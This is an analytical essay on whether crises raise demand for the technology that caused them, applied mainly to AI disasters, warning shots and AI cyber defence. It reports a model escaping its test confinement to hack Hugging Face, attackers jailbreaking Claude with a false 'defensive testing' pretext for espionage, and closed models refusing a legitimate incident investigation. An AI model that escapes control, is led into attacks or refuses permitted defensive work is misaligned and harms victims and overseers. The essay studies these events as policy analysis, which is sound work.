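# Crises that raise demand for the technology implicated in them

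## What it means for a crisis to raise demand for its own cause

In February 2021 a winter storm cut off electricity to more than 4.5 million people in Texas, some of them for four days. Natural gas plants made up 58 percent of the generating units that failed across the region, and wind made up 27 percent, according to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's summary of its inquiry, *Final report February 2021 freeze underscores winterization recommendations* (2021). Two years later the Texas legislature set up a fund to lend companies billions of dollars for new gas plants.

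The Texas fund is an example of a crisis raising demand for a technology implicated in it. A technology is implicated if it caused the crisis, carried it or made it worse, or if many people believe that it did. Demand includes people buying the technology, governments funding it and organisations depending on it more than before. Artificial intelligence could follow the same pattern if it did great harm and the people and states that suffered bought AI to protect themselves, though they might also turn against it.

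The definition should include belief because buyers act on what they believe. The Texas Tribune reported that Governor Greg Abbott and other Republican leaders blamed wind and solar power after the storm, although ice had also disabled gas plants and some of the pipelines that feed them. Lawmakers then argued that the state needed power on demand, which to them meant gas. Paying for more of what failed can seem prudent to people who blame something else, even if it looks paradoxical to outsiders. The 58 percent figure is a share of the units that failed, so it shows that gas was deeply involved, but not that a gas plant was more likely to fail than a wind turbine.

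### Three things that "more" can mean

"More of the technology" can mean that people acquire more units of the same product, that they spend more on that class of technology as a whole, or that somebody develops more capable versions. People often confuse these, but one can rise while another falls.

Suppose the hauliers in a country buy 10,000 braking computers a year for their lorries, at $1,000 each. A fault in the computers causes a pile-up that kills dozens of people. The next year the hauliers buy only 6,000, but they insist on a $3,000 model with a second, independent sensor. Unit sales fall, but spending rises from $10 million to $18 million. The manufacturer, afraid of lawsuits, moves its engineers to testing and cancels the next generation, which would have steered as well as braked, so the technology advances more slowly. The reverse is just as easy to imagine, with sales collapsing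 while the government pays for research into a far more capable computer.

Responding to a crisis with "more AI" can mean using more of it or extending what it can do, and this difference matters a good deal. A bank may run more copies of a program it already has, and a ministry may double its budget for AI security tools, but neither step makes AI more capable. A laboratory does that when it trains a stronger model than any before it.

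### Implicated, or merely useful

A crisis raises demand for its own cause when protective demand, meaning purchases or funding intended to guard against a harm, goes to the same class of technology that was implicated in the harm. For example, if criminals use AI to defraud a bank's customers, the bank adds to demand for AI if it buys an AI fraud detector, but not if it hires more clerks to check payments. Technologies that do well in a crisis simply because they help are a different case. Video calls boomed during COVID-19 but played no part in spreading the virus.

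If the class of technology is defined broadly enough, almost any crisis qualifies, since a blackout always leaves people wanting electricity. "Gas plants" is a fair class for Texas because the legislature could have paid for something else.

### Four channels

The most familiar channel is self-protection. People who can't remove a spreading danger buy the dangerous thing themselves because it is the best protection available. American light trucks, a class that includes pickups and sport utility vehicles, are an example. A heavy vehicle protects its own occupants at the expense of whoever it hits, so every truck on the road gives the next buyer a reason to want one. *Traffic safety and vehicle choice* (Li, 2012) estimates that a light truck imposes $2,444 in accident costs on other people over its life, and attributes 12 percent of the new light trucks sold in 2006, and 204 deaths, to this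 "arms race". Some people who buy guns after a mass shooting reason in much the same way, though no single disaster started the arms race in trucks.

A crisis can also make people replace what they own. *Risk Society* (Beck, 1992) gives the example of heavily polluting cars, which become unsaleable once drivers recognise the harm, giving their makers a market for new models. Software customers also had to decide whether to replace a product after the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when a faulty update to a security program crashed computers around the world. Replacement favours improved versions and can raise sales without raising the number of units in use. This demand runs out, usually once the old stock has gone.

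Fear of falling behind a rival, by contrast, can raise demand without any fault in the technology. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, the Soviet State Defense Committee ordered the creation of a special committee to supervise nuclear research and the development of an atomic bomb. The Soviet Union already had a small wartime programme, but Hiroshima made it urgent. The bomb had worked, and the scale of the destruction was the reason to want one. This channel creates the strongest demand for more capable versions of the technology, because a state that only matches its rival's last weapon is still behind.

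The last way a crisis can raise demand is by making people fear that the product will soon be restricted. In 2019 a wave of sometimes deadly lung injuries linked to vaping led Massachusetts to ban sales of vaping products, and Tempera and Allen reported that panicky customers rushed to some shops on the evening of the announcement. Users posted photographs of what they had bought on internet forums, and others made desperate offers to buy some. The injuries raised demand only because they led people to expect a shortage.

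A better measurement of the same behaviour comes from a case without a crisis. Dong and Klaiber (2019), in *Consumer stockpiling in response to the U.S. EISA "light bulb ban"*, studied a federal rule that ended the production and import of incandescent bulbs in stages, beginning with the 100-watt bulb. Because the rule hit one wattage first, they could separate its effect from other influences on bulb sales. Stockpiling raised sales of 100-watt bulbs by 96.9 percent per store per week. Such a surge consists partly of purchases that people would otherwise have made later, since a household with a cupboard full of bulbs stops buying them. High sales just after a disaster may therefore be a poor guide to demand two years later.

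### A test for genuine cases

Three conditions separate a genuine case from a coincidence:

- the technology was implicated in the crisis;
- demand for it rose above the trend it was already on;
- the crisis was the reason for the rise.

The main difficulty in telling whether a crisis raised demand is that demand may already have been growing. If sales of a product are growing by 30 percent a year, they will be higher after a disaster even if the disaster had no effect on them. AI is growing so fast that almost any before-and-after comparison can mislead. Spending totals can mislead too. *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026) reported findings by the research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search that AI had become the main driver of new security spending, while security spending as a whole was growing only modestly. Buyers may have wanted more protection,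 but they may also have moved money from one part of the budget to another.

Texas shows how hard the conditions are to meet. Gas was implicated, and public money for gas plants rose. The fund eventually reached $10 billion, including $7.2 billion for building new plants, but the plants were slower to appear. By the summer of 2025, according to The Texas Tribune, regulators had approved two loans worth $321 million for 578 megawatts of capacity. The state expected to need roughly 62,500 more megawatts by 2030. Companies had withdrawn seven of the 25 applications that reached the review stage. Turbines were scarce and expensive, and solar panels with batteries were cheaper to install. A year later, *Texas fund fuels part-time gas power plants* (Webb, 2026) reported that about $3 billion had been awarded to seven projects and that two new units were running in Houston.

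Even those plants may not be a result of the storm. Rafael Anchía, a Democratic state legislator, told the Tribune he believed that the applicants had planned to build anyway and were taking advantage of cheap public loans. And by 2026, officials were defending the fund by pointing to the growth of data centres and renewables, which have nothing to do with the storm. So the storm raised legislators' demand for gas plants, but it is unclear whether it has led companies to build any that they would not have built otherwise.

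### Beck's bottomless market

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck made the best-known general argument that industry profits from its own hazards. In his "risk society", people worry less about getting their share of wealth and more about avoiding the dangers that producing it creates, such as radiation and toxins in food.

Eating satisfies hunger, but risks, Beck writes, are a "bottomless barrel of demands". Most modern hazards are invisible, and people know of them only through experts and the media, so a change in what counts as dangerous can quickly create a new market. Suppliers then treat the symptoms. They install filters without removing the source of the pollution, so both the hazard and the demand for filters persist. Some sellers also cause the harm they treat, as in Beck's example of chemists who make people ill and then sell them pills for the illness. In his account, even protesters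 help create demand, because they publicize the danger before anyone has a product to sell against it.

Beck called this a trend and doubted that it could last. He argued that if the sources of the hazards remain, the hazards keep growing despite the filters until nobody wants the profits. He also described the opposite outcome in the same book. When the public recognises a risk, markets may collapse, capital may lose value and officials may start to interfere in how firms run their plants.

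Beck gives reasons why a hazard might open a market and reasons why it might destroy one, but no rule for telling which will happen. Nor does he separate demand for more of the same technology from demand for industry's products in general. A town that buys smoke filters gives industry more business without asking for more of what makes the smoke. The allergy pill comes closer, since it comes from the industry that caused the allergy, but one example cannot show how common such cases are. Mythen (2005), in *From 'Goods' to 'Bads'?*, complained that Beck relied on a few repeated examples with little data behind them, and that he lumped together hazards as different as nuclear accidents, genetic technology and environmental damage. Mythen's main target was Beck's claims about who bears the risks, but the complaint applies equally here. Whether a disaster increases demand for its cause probably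 depends on whom people blame, what substitutes they have, and whether a rival is watching, details that Beck's broad account leaves out.

### AI agents, models and the ways they do harm

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of data, and its weights are the numbers that store what it learned. An AI agent is a model that plans and carries out the steps toward a user's goal with little human guidance, using tools such as a web browser or access to a company's files. Anyone with enough computing power can run thousands of copies of an agent, so more units can be available within hours, without a factory.

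Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. Many are closed, meaning that the company keeps the weights to itself, gives customers access through an app or website, and can revoke that access. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, and neither the company nor a government can then take them back. *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*, published by Hürriyet Daily News, reported that US moves to restrict access to top systems from Anthropic and OpenAI increased interest in open-weight models, especially Chinese ones, in July 2026. This closely resembles the vaping rush, except that downloaded weights don't get used up.

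AI can do harm through misuse or loss of control, and buyers may judge the two quite differently. Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system as a tool, as when a criminal has an agent break into a company. Loss of control is harm done by an AI system acting against the intentions of those who run it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, uses the term only for the extreme case, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. A victim of misuse can blame the criminal and go on trusting the tool, but after a loss of control, the victim would need some reason to believe that the AI sold as protection doesn't have the same defect as the AI that did the damage, since it might.

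A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI event that could prompt people to act but stops short of irreversible catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models the race to build AI of roughly human ability or better, predicts that a warning shot would change little unless it altered what the rivals stand to gain or lose. This differs from a common prediction, which the paper describes, that such an event would be AI's "Chernobyl moment" and lead the rivals to cooperate.

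There are three main views of how people would respond to an AI disaster. The first is that they would rely on AI more, because frightened buyers and governments would pay for more of it. The second is that they would need AI to defend against AI, because without it they would be too slow or too few to stop an attack by machines. The third is that they would turn against AI strongly enough to restrict its further development.

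## The view that an AI disaster would be answered with more AI

The fullest arguments that a disaster would not turn the world against AI come from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They want governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than all humans. Some people who share that aim expect a frightening accident to do much to win support for it. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be a mistake to count on one, partly because an accident might give AI companies a new reason to press ahead. They have an interest in this prediction because it supports their case for acting now, but they would prefer it to be wrong.

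### COVID-19 as a practice run

Soares (So8res on the forum LessWrong) set out his version in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022). In early 2021 he had urged effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money, to get governments to act sensibly on biological risk, because "this is a practice-run for AI". An obvious target was gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily, but by October 2022 no global ban was in sight.

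His argument has four steps:

- A pandemic that killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars did not lead governments to ban gain-of-function research.
- A ban should have been easy. Public money often pays for the laboratories, and the research has almost no constituency beyond "half-a-dozen researchers thinking it's cool and might be helpful".
- Restraining AI would be much harder, because enormous economic interests favour rushing ahead and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.
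- Governments that failed at the easy task, even after a huge shock, will therefore fail at the hard one.

Soares considered two reasons for optimism. The first was that AI may need only modest help from governments, a view he admitted he didn't really understand. The second was that the people giving good advice on pandemics may have been too junior for anyone to listen, and that their counterparts on AI may be more senior by the time it matters. He had some sympathy with the second, but anyone who relies on it has to explain why sensible advisers would have so much more influence in 2041 than they did in 2021.

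### How much one failure proves

The last step assumes that a government which fails at one policy problem must fail at every harder one. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, replied that governments are big and erratic enough to botch one task and manage a harder one, and that COVID-19 is only one case. He called this the only viable counterargument he had heard, but still put the remaining hope of a sane response to AI at perhaps 10 percent.

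Invented numbers can illustrate how much "just one example" should count. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that governments generally respond well to warning shots and that they don't. If they do, there might still have been a 40 percent chance of the pandemic passing without a ban, for reasons peculiar to that case. If they don't, the chance might have been 95 percent. After seeing no ban, this person should lower the probability that governments generally respond well from 50 percent to about 30 percent. This is a significant change, but it leaves them far less confident than Soares. Two commenters under Soares's post, Vaniver and Mau, took roughly this position. Vaniver insisted that failing at something easy must count as evidence about something hard. Mau agreed but thought the evidence much too weak to justify giving up on policy altogether.

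Commenters looking for more examples suggested the bans on chemical weapons and on CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Kaj Sotala recalled that the researcher Anders Sandberg had summed up his own work on such bans as "things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants to have them". Armies had found chemical weapons less useful than they had hoped, and manufacturers could replace CFCs. By that rule, AI would be among the hardest technologies to ban.

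Nuclear weapons fit the rule less well. Mau pointed out that states had far stronger reasons to want the bomb than biologists have to strengthen a virus, yet the bomb has spread very slowly. Another commenter, LawrenceC, answered that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep it from others, and that they protected many of the smaller states and could pressure them. The two powers restrained latecomers while they kept building their own weapons, but in AI the leaders themselves would have to stop.

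It is also unclear whether COVID-19 was a warning about laboratories. Fabian Schimpf noted that officials who believed the virus came from animals had no reason to see it as one. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, replied that governments had also neglected vaccine development, which would help against a virus from any source. His reply preserves the charge that governments were incompetent, but it weakens the use of gain-of-function research as the test, since a government would turn against the research only if it believed the research was to blame. The commenter habryka expected the same problem with AI, where people might blame one company's wicked chief executive and conclude that nothing was wrong with AI systems in general.

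Others thought Soares was focused on the wrong audience. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had always thought of a warning shot as something that would convince AI companies and draw more people into safety work. Thomas Larsen gave an 80 percent chance that a warning shot, if one came, would make civilisation spend more on safety and advance capabilities more cautiously, mostly because AI researchers would change their minds. Habryka offered to bet against him. Eli Lifland multiplied four rough guesses: a 75 percent chance of at least one warning shot, 50 percent that safety advocates would have a good plan ready, 35 percent that they would have the influence to carry it out, and 5 percent that the plan would then make the difference between doom and a good future. The result was 0.66 percent, which Lifland considered high for a question this important. It is so low mainly because of the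 last figure, which he called a gut-level guess.

Events in July 2026 gave both sides some evidence. An OpenAI model undergoing a test of its hacking skills escaped its confinement and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Soon afterwards more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, the audience Shah and Larsen had in mind, signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI. The letter did not itself impose any restraint. According to *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* (2026), on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, it made Kokotajlo significantly more hopeful, while Soares judged it too little, too late. By the autumn MIRI was telling its supporters that the global conversation on AI had begun, partly because of a series of rogue AI incidents.

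### From no ban to more AI

Even if Soares's argument is right, it shows only that governments would fail to restrain AI after a disaster. Their inaction would not itself raise demand, so a prediction of more AI also has to explain why a disaster would make people want more of it.

The commenter jacob_cannell found an explanation in the history of the atomic bomb. The weapon first appeared in science fiction. Then the physicist Leo Szilard realised that it was feasible and recruited Einstein to help him warn governments. The governments listened, but they sped up the work instead of coordinating on a ban. On this reading, Soares should worry less that officials will ignore the danger of AI than that they will believe in it and respond by speeding up AI development.

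*Warning shots*, an August 2026 essay in the newsletter The Real AI, draws on the same history to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that disasters such as Chernobyl and 9/11 are the wrong comparison, because politicians could mostly wait for those to happen before acting, whereas AI threatens their own lives. Governments understood how destructive nuclear weapons would be before anyone had detonated one, and after the war the United States and the Soviet Union both at least professed to want complete disarmament, though they could not agree on the details. But the order of events favours jacob_cannell, because the crash programme came first and the later talk of disarmament led to none. Leaders who fear a weapon will still build it if they think having it makes them safer.

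Yudkowsky and Soares offered a different explanation in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the online resources for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence would give no warning shots, because an AI able to kill everyone would not blunder and leave people time to switch it off. Any disaster that people survive would therefore almost certainly come from a much weaker AI, and developers could blame the disaster on that weakness.

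They give two examples. Suppose a terrorist uses AI to make a bioweapon that kills a large part of the population. The AI companies might say that the real danger was always AI in the wrong hands, and that the public must let them hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. Or suppose the terrorist had to "jailbreak" the AI, or trick it into ignoring its safety rules. The companies might say that the trick worked only because the AI was too stupid to notice it, so the next one must be more intelligent and more aware of its circumstances. This second argument is more sweeping than the argument for a new protective product, since it turns any successful attack on a model's safeguards into a reason to make every model more capable.

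Yudkowsky and Soares allow that this may be too cynical. Both examples are also cases of misuse, and "make it smarter" ought to be harder to argue for after a loss of control. But the Hugging Face break-in was a loss of control, and the company still responded by asking for more AI. According to Alexander, Hugging Face said that the leading closed models had refused to help it investigate because their safeguards mistook the request for an attack, and that a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, had helped. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked for $100 million to build cyber defences with the best open and closed models.

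Delangue also passed on commentary that praised the Chinese model for a heroic stand, although GLM-5.2 only analysed the records after the attack had succeeded completely, and did not identify the culprit. Alexander points out that Hugging Face benefits commercially when open-weight models become more prominent. The episode therefore shows a company that stood to benefit making the argument that Yudkowsky and Soares predicted. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary victims would find the argument convincing.

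Improving the technology that failed can be a sensible response to a disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967. NASA's engineers traced the probable causes, which included damaged wiring near a leaky coolant line and a cabin full of pure oxygen, and six of the seven crews that later set out to land on the moon did so. They argue that AI companies can't do the same. When a model misbehaves, nobody can find the faulty part, so the company retrains the model until the behaviour is rare. That is a good reason for buyers to distrust the improved version, but frightened buyers may not know the difference between retraining a model and finding and fixing its fault.

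### The concession about Iraq

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that politicians might instead use a minor disaster caused by an unimpressive AI to justify a ban on superintelligence. They compare this to the aftermath of the attacks of 11 September 2001, which terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan had organised. The United States went on to overthrow the largely unrelated government of Iraq. Some American officials had already wanted to do so, and the attacks gave them an excuse.

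The concession weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's argument more than they acknowledge. If a disaster can bring about a policy that has little to do with its cause, it no longer matters much that the disaster came from a weak AI. Developers could use it to sell a smarter model or legislators could use it to ban one, depending on who had an explanation ready and an audience willing to believe it. Yudkowsky and Soares more or less accept this, since they say a ban would need people in governments who were already prepared. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* similarly argues that a disaster warns only members of the public who already have some idea of what it would mean.

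The audience for warnings about AI has grown. Fortune (2026) observed that when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton quit his job in May 2023 to warn about the technology, there was no meaningful public backlash against it, and data centres were not yet a political issue. Both had changed by early 2026. *Preparing for a warning shot* suggests that an incident would also make it easier for officials to act, because governments find it hard to justify rules against abstract future risks and could instead respond to something that had already gone wrong. They might then consider pauses and compulsory oversight, but they might also consider a large programme of AI defence, since that too would be a response to the incident.

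### Eight conditions for a warning that works

In 2026 a group of researchers who also favour halting frontier AI development broke the problem into parts. They listed what a warning shot would need in order to bring about effective restraint:

- Likelihood: the event has to be plausible, given what people know now.
- Timeliness: it has to come while prevention is still possible.
- Viscerality: it has to make a strong impression.
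- Suddenness: it has to happen fast enough for people to experience a single moment instead of a gradual change they get used to.
- Unexpectedness: it has to fall well outside what people thought plausible, or they will put it down to bad luck.
- Attribution: people have to believe that AI caused it, whether or not it did.
- Backlash: it has to make people hostile to further AI development instead of enthusiastic about it.
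- An available response: a workable policy has to exist already, with well-placed advocates.

The researchers did not grade the available response, because it depends more on preparation than on the event. Of the remaining seven factors, backlash determines whether an AI disaster would be answered with more AI. A disaster could be sudden, shocking and clearly caused by AI, yet still increase demand for AI. Backlash can also fade less obviously, when a government spends on coping with the next disaster and does nothing about the source of the danger.

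Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) asks why the Hugging Face break-in in July alarmed American officials when worse events had not. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records, and hardly anyone in the policy world reacted. The article suggests that the July break-in may have alarmed officials partly because the AI companies themselves said it mattered. If so, the companies with the most to lose from a backlash have a good deal of influence over whether one starts.

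### Pandemics

Of the several kinds of disaster the researchers considered, an AI-assisted pandemic scores best on shock, since it would be visceral, sudden and unexpected. Its score on timing is less certain, because a severe pandemic might leave governments too overwhelmed to make policy while doing little to slow the AI companies.

Tracing a pandemic to AI would be even harder. Scientists still don't know how COVID-19 began, or where the influenza of 1918 did, and a virus that someone designed with AI might carry no sign of it. The company that ran the model could search its records, if it had kept them. Companies tend to keep conversations for long only when their systems flag them as dangerous, and a system that failed to stop an attacker may also have failed to flag the conversation. The company might prefer to hide what it found. A careful attacker would spread the work over several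 accounts and models, or avoid company-run models.

The public also does not turn against AI. People have long heard that AI will transform medicine, and doctors and officials would probably use it to fight the outbreak. Even sensible prevention could add to demand, because one way to stop the next attack is to have AI screen orders for synthetic DNA. The researchers conclude that a pandemic would give governments a clear excuse to speed up AI. This closely resembles Yudkowsky and Soares's bioweapon example, except that no company has to mislead anybody. If people never learn of AI's part in the outbreak and then see AI help to end it, they will reasonably want more AI.

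### Weapons

Military uses of AI provoke even less backlash, because the harm falls on an enemy. In 2017 the US military began developing the Maven Smart System, which uses AI to pick out targets from large amounts of surveillance data. About 80,000 American personnel now use it. Image-recognition models made targeting ten times faster, and language models have since made it another five times faster. Much of this is secret, and it arrived in small steps, so no single event has shocked the public. Sceptical operators reportedly come to accept the system as they use it. The researchers expect that if a rival caught up, American commanders would want a longer lead.

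Armed robots are more visible. Drones that dropped tear gas on crowds caused local outrage in 2018 and 2024, but had no lasting effect on policy. Footage of machines suppressing protesters in a rich democracy might do more, but people could easily blame the police or the manufacturer rather than the companies developing AI. Robots used on the battlefield may even be popular. Ukraine's General Staff says robotic platforms have reduced casualties among its personnel by up to 30 percent, and the researchers expect that people who see robots destroyed in place of soldiers will want their own army to have them.

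The last military case is AI-written software that lets one drone defeat ten others with the same hardware. The researchers can imagine hostility only from governments that have fallen behind and have good enough intelligence to know it. Even those governments may try to catch up rather than turn against the technology. The Soviet government was in that position in August 1945, and it sped up work on its own bomb.

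### Attacks on infrastructure

A cyberattack on power, water or fuel supplies is fairly easy to attribute to AI, because an agent's speed can give it away and the company that runs the model may report the attack itself. How visceral the attack feels depends on whether it halts daily life. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. Their technical skill impressed security professionals but few other people. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down and paid a $4.4 million ransom, and drivers queued for petrol.

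An attack of this kind would be less surprising, since experts have warned of such attacks for years and films have shown them. If a hostile state were responsible, the public would probably direct its anger at that state, and few people would think much about AI policy during an international crisis.

The researchers think any hostility to AI would most likely turn into demand for AI defence. Developers already have an argument for this. Anthropic, for example, has said that the abilities that make its models useful to attackers also make them crucial to defenders. A utility whose control room has just been taken over by an AI can find that argument persuasive without any lobbying.

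They do describe an exception. If the damage were severe enough and kept happening, people would stop putting up with it and begin to suspect that AI defence cannot keep pace with AI attack. The researchers do not say how much damage that would take.

The exception is hard to reconcile with their other conditions. Attacks that keep happening stop being surprising, and people may get used to them before they lose faith in the defence. A failed defence is also hard to interpret. A hospital whose AI security system misses an intruder could conclude that such systems don't work or that it should have bought a more expensive one, and the seller will recommend the second conclusion. To find out, the hospital would need to know whether well-protected hospitals get hacked as often as the rest, and it is unlikely to have those figures during a wave of attacks. Even a hospital that no longer trusts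 AI defence still has to keep intruders out, and it may keep paying for the product if nothing else is fast enough.

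## The view that AI is the necessary defence against AI

A hospital that keeps paying for AI defence after losing faith in it may still be making the right choice. Many people in computer security believe that the victims of AI attacks would need more AI, however they felt about it, because nothing else could keep the attackers out. Companies that sell AI make this case most loudly, but it could be sound all the same. It has four steps:

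1. Nobody can make attackers give up AI.
2. AI attacks come too fast, and in too great numbers, for people to stop them unaided.
3. The abilities that let a model find a weakness in software also let it repair the weakness.
4. Defenders who refuse to use AI will therefore lose to attackers who use it.

The claim that attackers will keep the technology rests largely on open-weight models, which no company can recall. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman writes in *The Defender's Window* that in 2026 the company began releasing its models' hacking abilities only to defenders it trusted, and that other developers have since published open-weight models only a few months behind. Restricting the best models therefore gives defenders only a short head start.

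Brockman uses his own website as an example of repair. He asked ChatGPT to look for security problems, and in about 15 minutes it found 13, including a gap that would have let attackers forge emails from him. It then spent an hour fixing them. Many of the 13 were probably harmless on their own. The case was also easy because hardly anyone suffers if a personal website goes down for an afternoon, whereas a water company can't let a program change its control systems so freely.

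The argument works best as advice to a single defender. Suppose attacks cost a water company $1 million a year when nobody uses AI, $10 million when only the attackers use it, and $4 million, including the price of the software, when both sides do. The company can't choose what the attackers do, so it should buy the software and save $6 million a year. It will still be $3 million a year worse off than before anyone had AI. Americans who buy light trucks to protect themselves from other light trucks are in much the same position. The argument therefore justifies buying AI once attackers have it, but it can't justify having built the AI they use.

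The case for building more capable AI depends on a further assumption, that somebody else will build it anyway. If attackers' models stopped improving, the models that defenders already have might be good enough.

### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

The best-known statement of the argument comes from Anthropic, whose own product had just been used to carry out an attack. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that in mid-September 2025 the company noticed suspicious activity by users of Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the users were a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had succeeded in a few cases.

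People chose the targets and tricked Claude into cooperating, partly by saying it was doing defensive tests for a security firm. Claude then explored the targets' systems, found weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. It collected passwords, sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy, and documented its work for use in later attacks. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decisions per campaign.

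At the peak of the attack, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, which Anthropic said no human hackers could match. The company had first written "thousands of requests per second" but corrected this a day later. Ordinary scanning software has long sent requests much faster than a few per second, but it follows a fixed routine, whereas Claude could read the responses and decide what to try next. Claude also invented passwords and presented public information as secret, mistakes that Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Ten months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face with nobody directing them.

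Anthropic then asked why it should keep developing and releasing its models if people could misuse them on this scale. It answered that defenders needed the same abilities. Its investigators had used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the case, and it advised other security teams to experiment with AI for detecting threats, finding weaknesses and responding to break-ins.

The campaign supports this answer less well than Anthropic implied. Over ten days, the company identified the attackers' accounts, which it banned, and it also warned the targets. Claude helped people read the records, but Anthropic could act only because the attackers were using a model on its own service. If they had used an open-weight model, nobody could have banned them, and the 30 targets would have had to defend themselves. The case is therefore good evidence for keeping dangerous models closed, but it supports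 AI defence only if the next attackers use a model that nobody can switch off.

Anthropic's question also covered developing models and releasing them, and a need for defence doesn't settle whether to do either. A company could supply a model to defenders without selling it to the public, as OpenAI later tried to do with its models' hacking abilities. Claude's usefulness to Anthropic's investigators in 2025 shows that defenders could use the models available then, but not that they needed the next ones.

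### What defenders should buy, and from whom

Those who issued warnings in 2026 agreed that time was short, but differed considerably on how much of the solution was AI. In June the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, predicted in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that frontier models would transform both attack and defence within months. CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* reported that the agencies expected the hacking abilities of the most advanced models to become broadly available within the year, despite AI companies' efforts to restrict them.

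The agencies admitted that most of their advice was old. They told organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install security updates faster, replace software that its maker no longer supports, limit who can reach critical systems, and rehearse for a break-in. They also said that defenders must use AI because their adversaries already do, but warned that success "will not come from having the most tools". Because the agencies sell no security products, they are more credible than a seller on whether something cheaper would be enough, although an alarming threat could help their budgets.

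More than 100 companies and other organisations asked for a good deal more AI in an open letter on 27 August, which Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) described as a warning that defenders had only months to prepare. It came out the day after OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, as TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* noted. The text, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, has requests for four groups:

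- Every organisation should treat cyber defence as an emergency. It should use cheaper models to check its systems broadly and frontier models for the hardest problems.
- Security companies should strengthen their products with AI and help operators of critical infrastructure install them.
- Governments should pay for defence at essential services that lack staff or money, give more defenders access to AI with hacking abilities, and punish attackers.
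- Frontier AI companies should provide models, training and "significant funding", especially to poorer defenders.

The signatories did not ask AI companies to slow down. They even suggested that it could be good for hacking abilities to advance worldwide, because no single company should control the future.

Many of the signatories would profit if others took their advice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell the models, Amazon and Microsoft rent out the computers that run them, AMD and Micron make chips, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products. Public money for a hospital's defences would end up with firms like these. But the list OpenAI published also includes Citi, Visa, General Motors and Zurich Insurance, which buy far more security than they sell, so their signatures are better evidence that the fear is genuine. No hospital or water utility signed, although the letter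 describes both as at risk.

Brockman is open about the commercial side of his advice to defenders. He recommends OpenAI's products by name, and adds that competitors make plenty of others and that the choice matters less than getting capable AI to defenders quickly. He may well be right, but a water company with a small budget has to choose between buying an AI agent and replacing a 20-year-old control system, and he has a commercial interest only in the first. He also tells readers to invest in the basics.

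Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a broader programme in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wants people to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers. He called this "d/acc", where "acc" means acceleration and "d" can mean defence, decentralisation or democracy. His examples include cleaner indoor air and better vaccines against epidemics, software that can be mathematically proved secure, and tools that help people judge whether what they read is true. Much of this needs no AI. A model that checks code for flaws fits the programme if defenders gain more from it than attackers, but a general-purpose model that is simply more capable has no obvious place in it.

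Buterin has also considered restraint. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he discussed a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment, if legal liability for AI harms proved too weak. He has a commercial interest, since blockchains and related cryptography are among the technologies he wants to speed up. Even so, following his programme after an AI disaster might mean spending most of the money on air filters and better-written software.

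### From criminals to a rogue AI

So far the attackers have been people, but after a loss of control the attacker would be the AI itself, and defenders might not know it at first. The American research organisation RAND ran an exercise in which participants advised the US president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential* reports that working out who was responsible was a key need, because the international response depended on it. A government that mistook a rogue AI for a foreign state might threaten the wrong party while the AI kept spreading.

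A defence that worked against any attacker would make the mistake less harmful. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that if people could stop a superintelligence when it tried to do harm, they would be safe both from one that had escaped control and from one that faithfully served a terrorist, a rogue state or a company trying to take over. Even open-weight models would no longer threaten human survival. Making one model trustworthy can't achieve this, because somebody else can still build or misuse another. Such a defence is clearly attractive but would be difficult to build, as the paper's title acknowledges.

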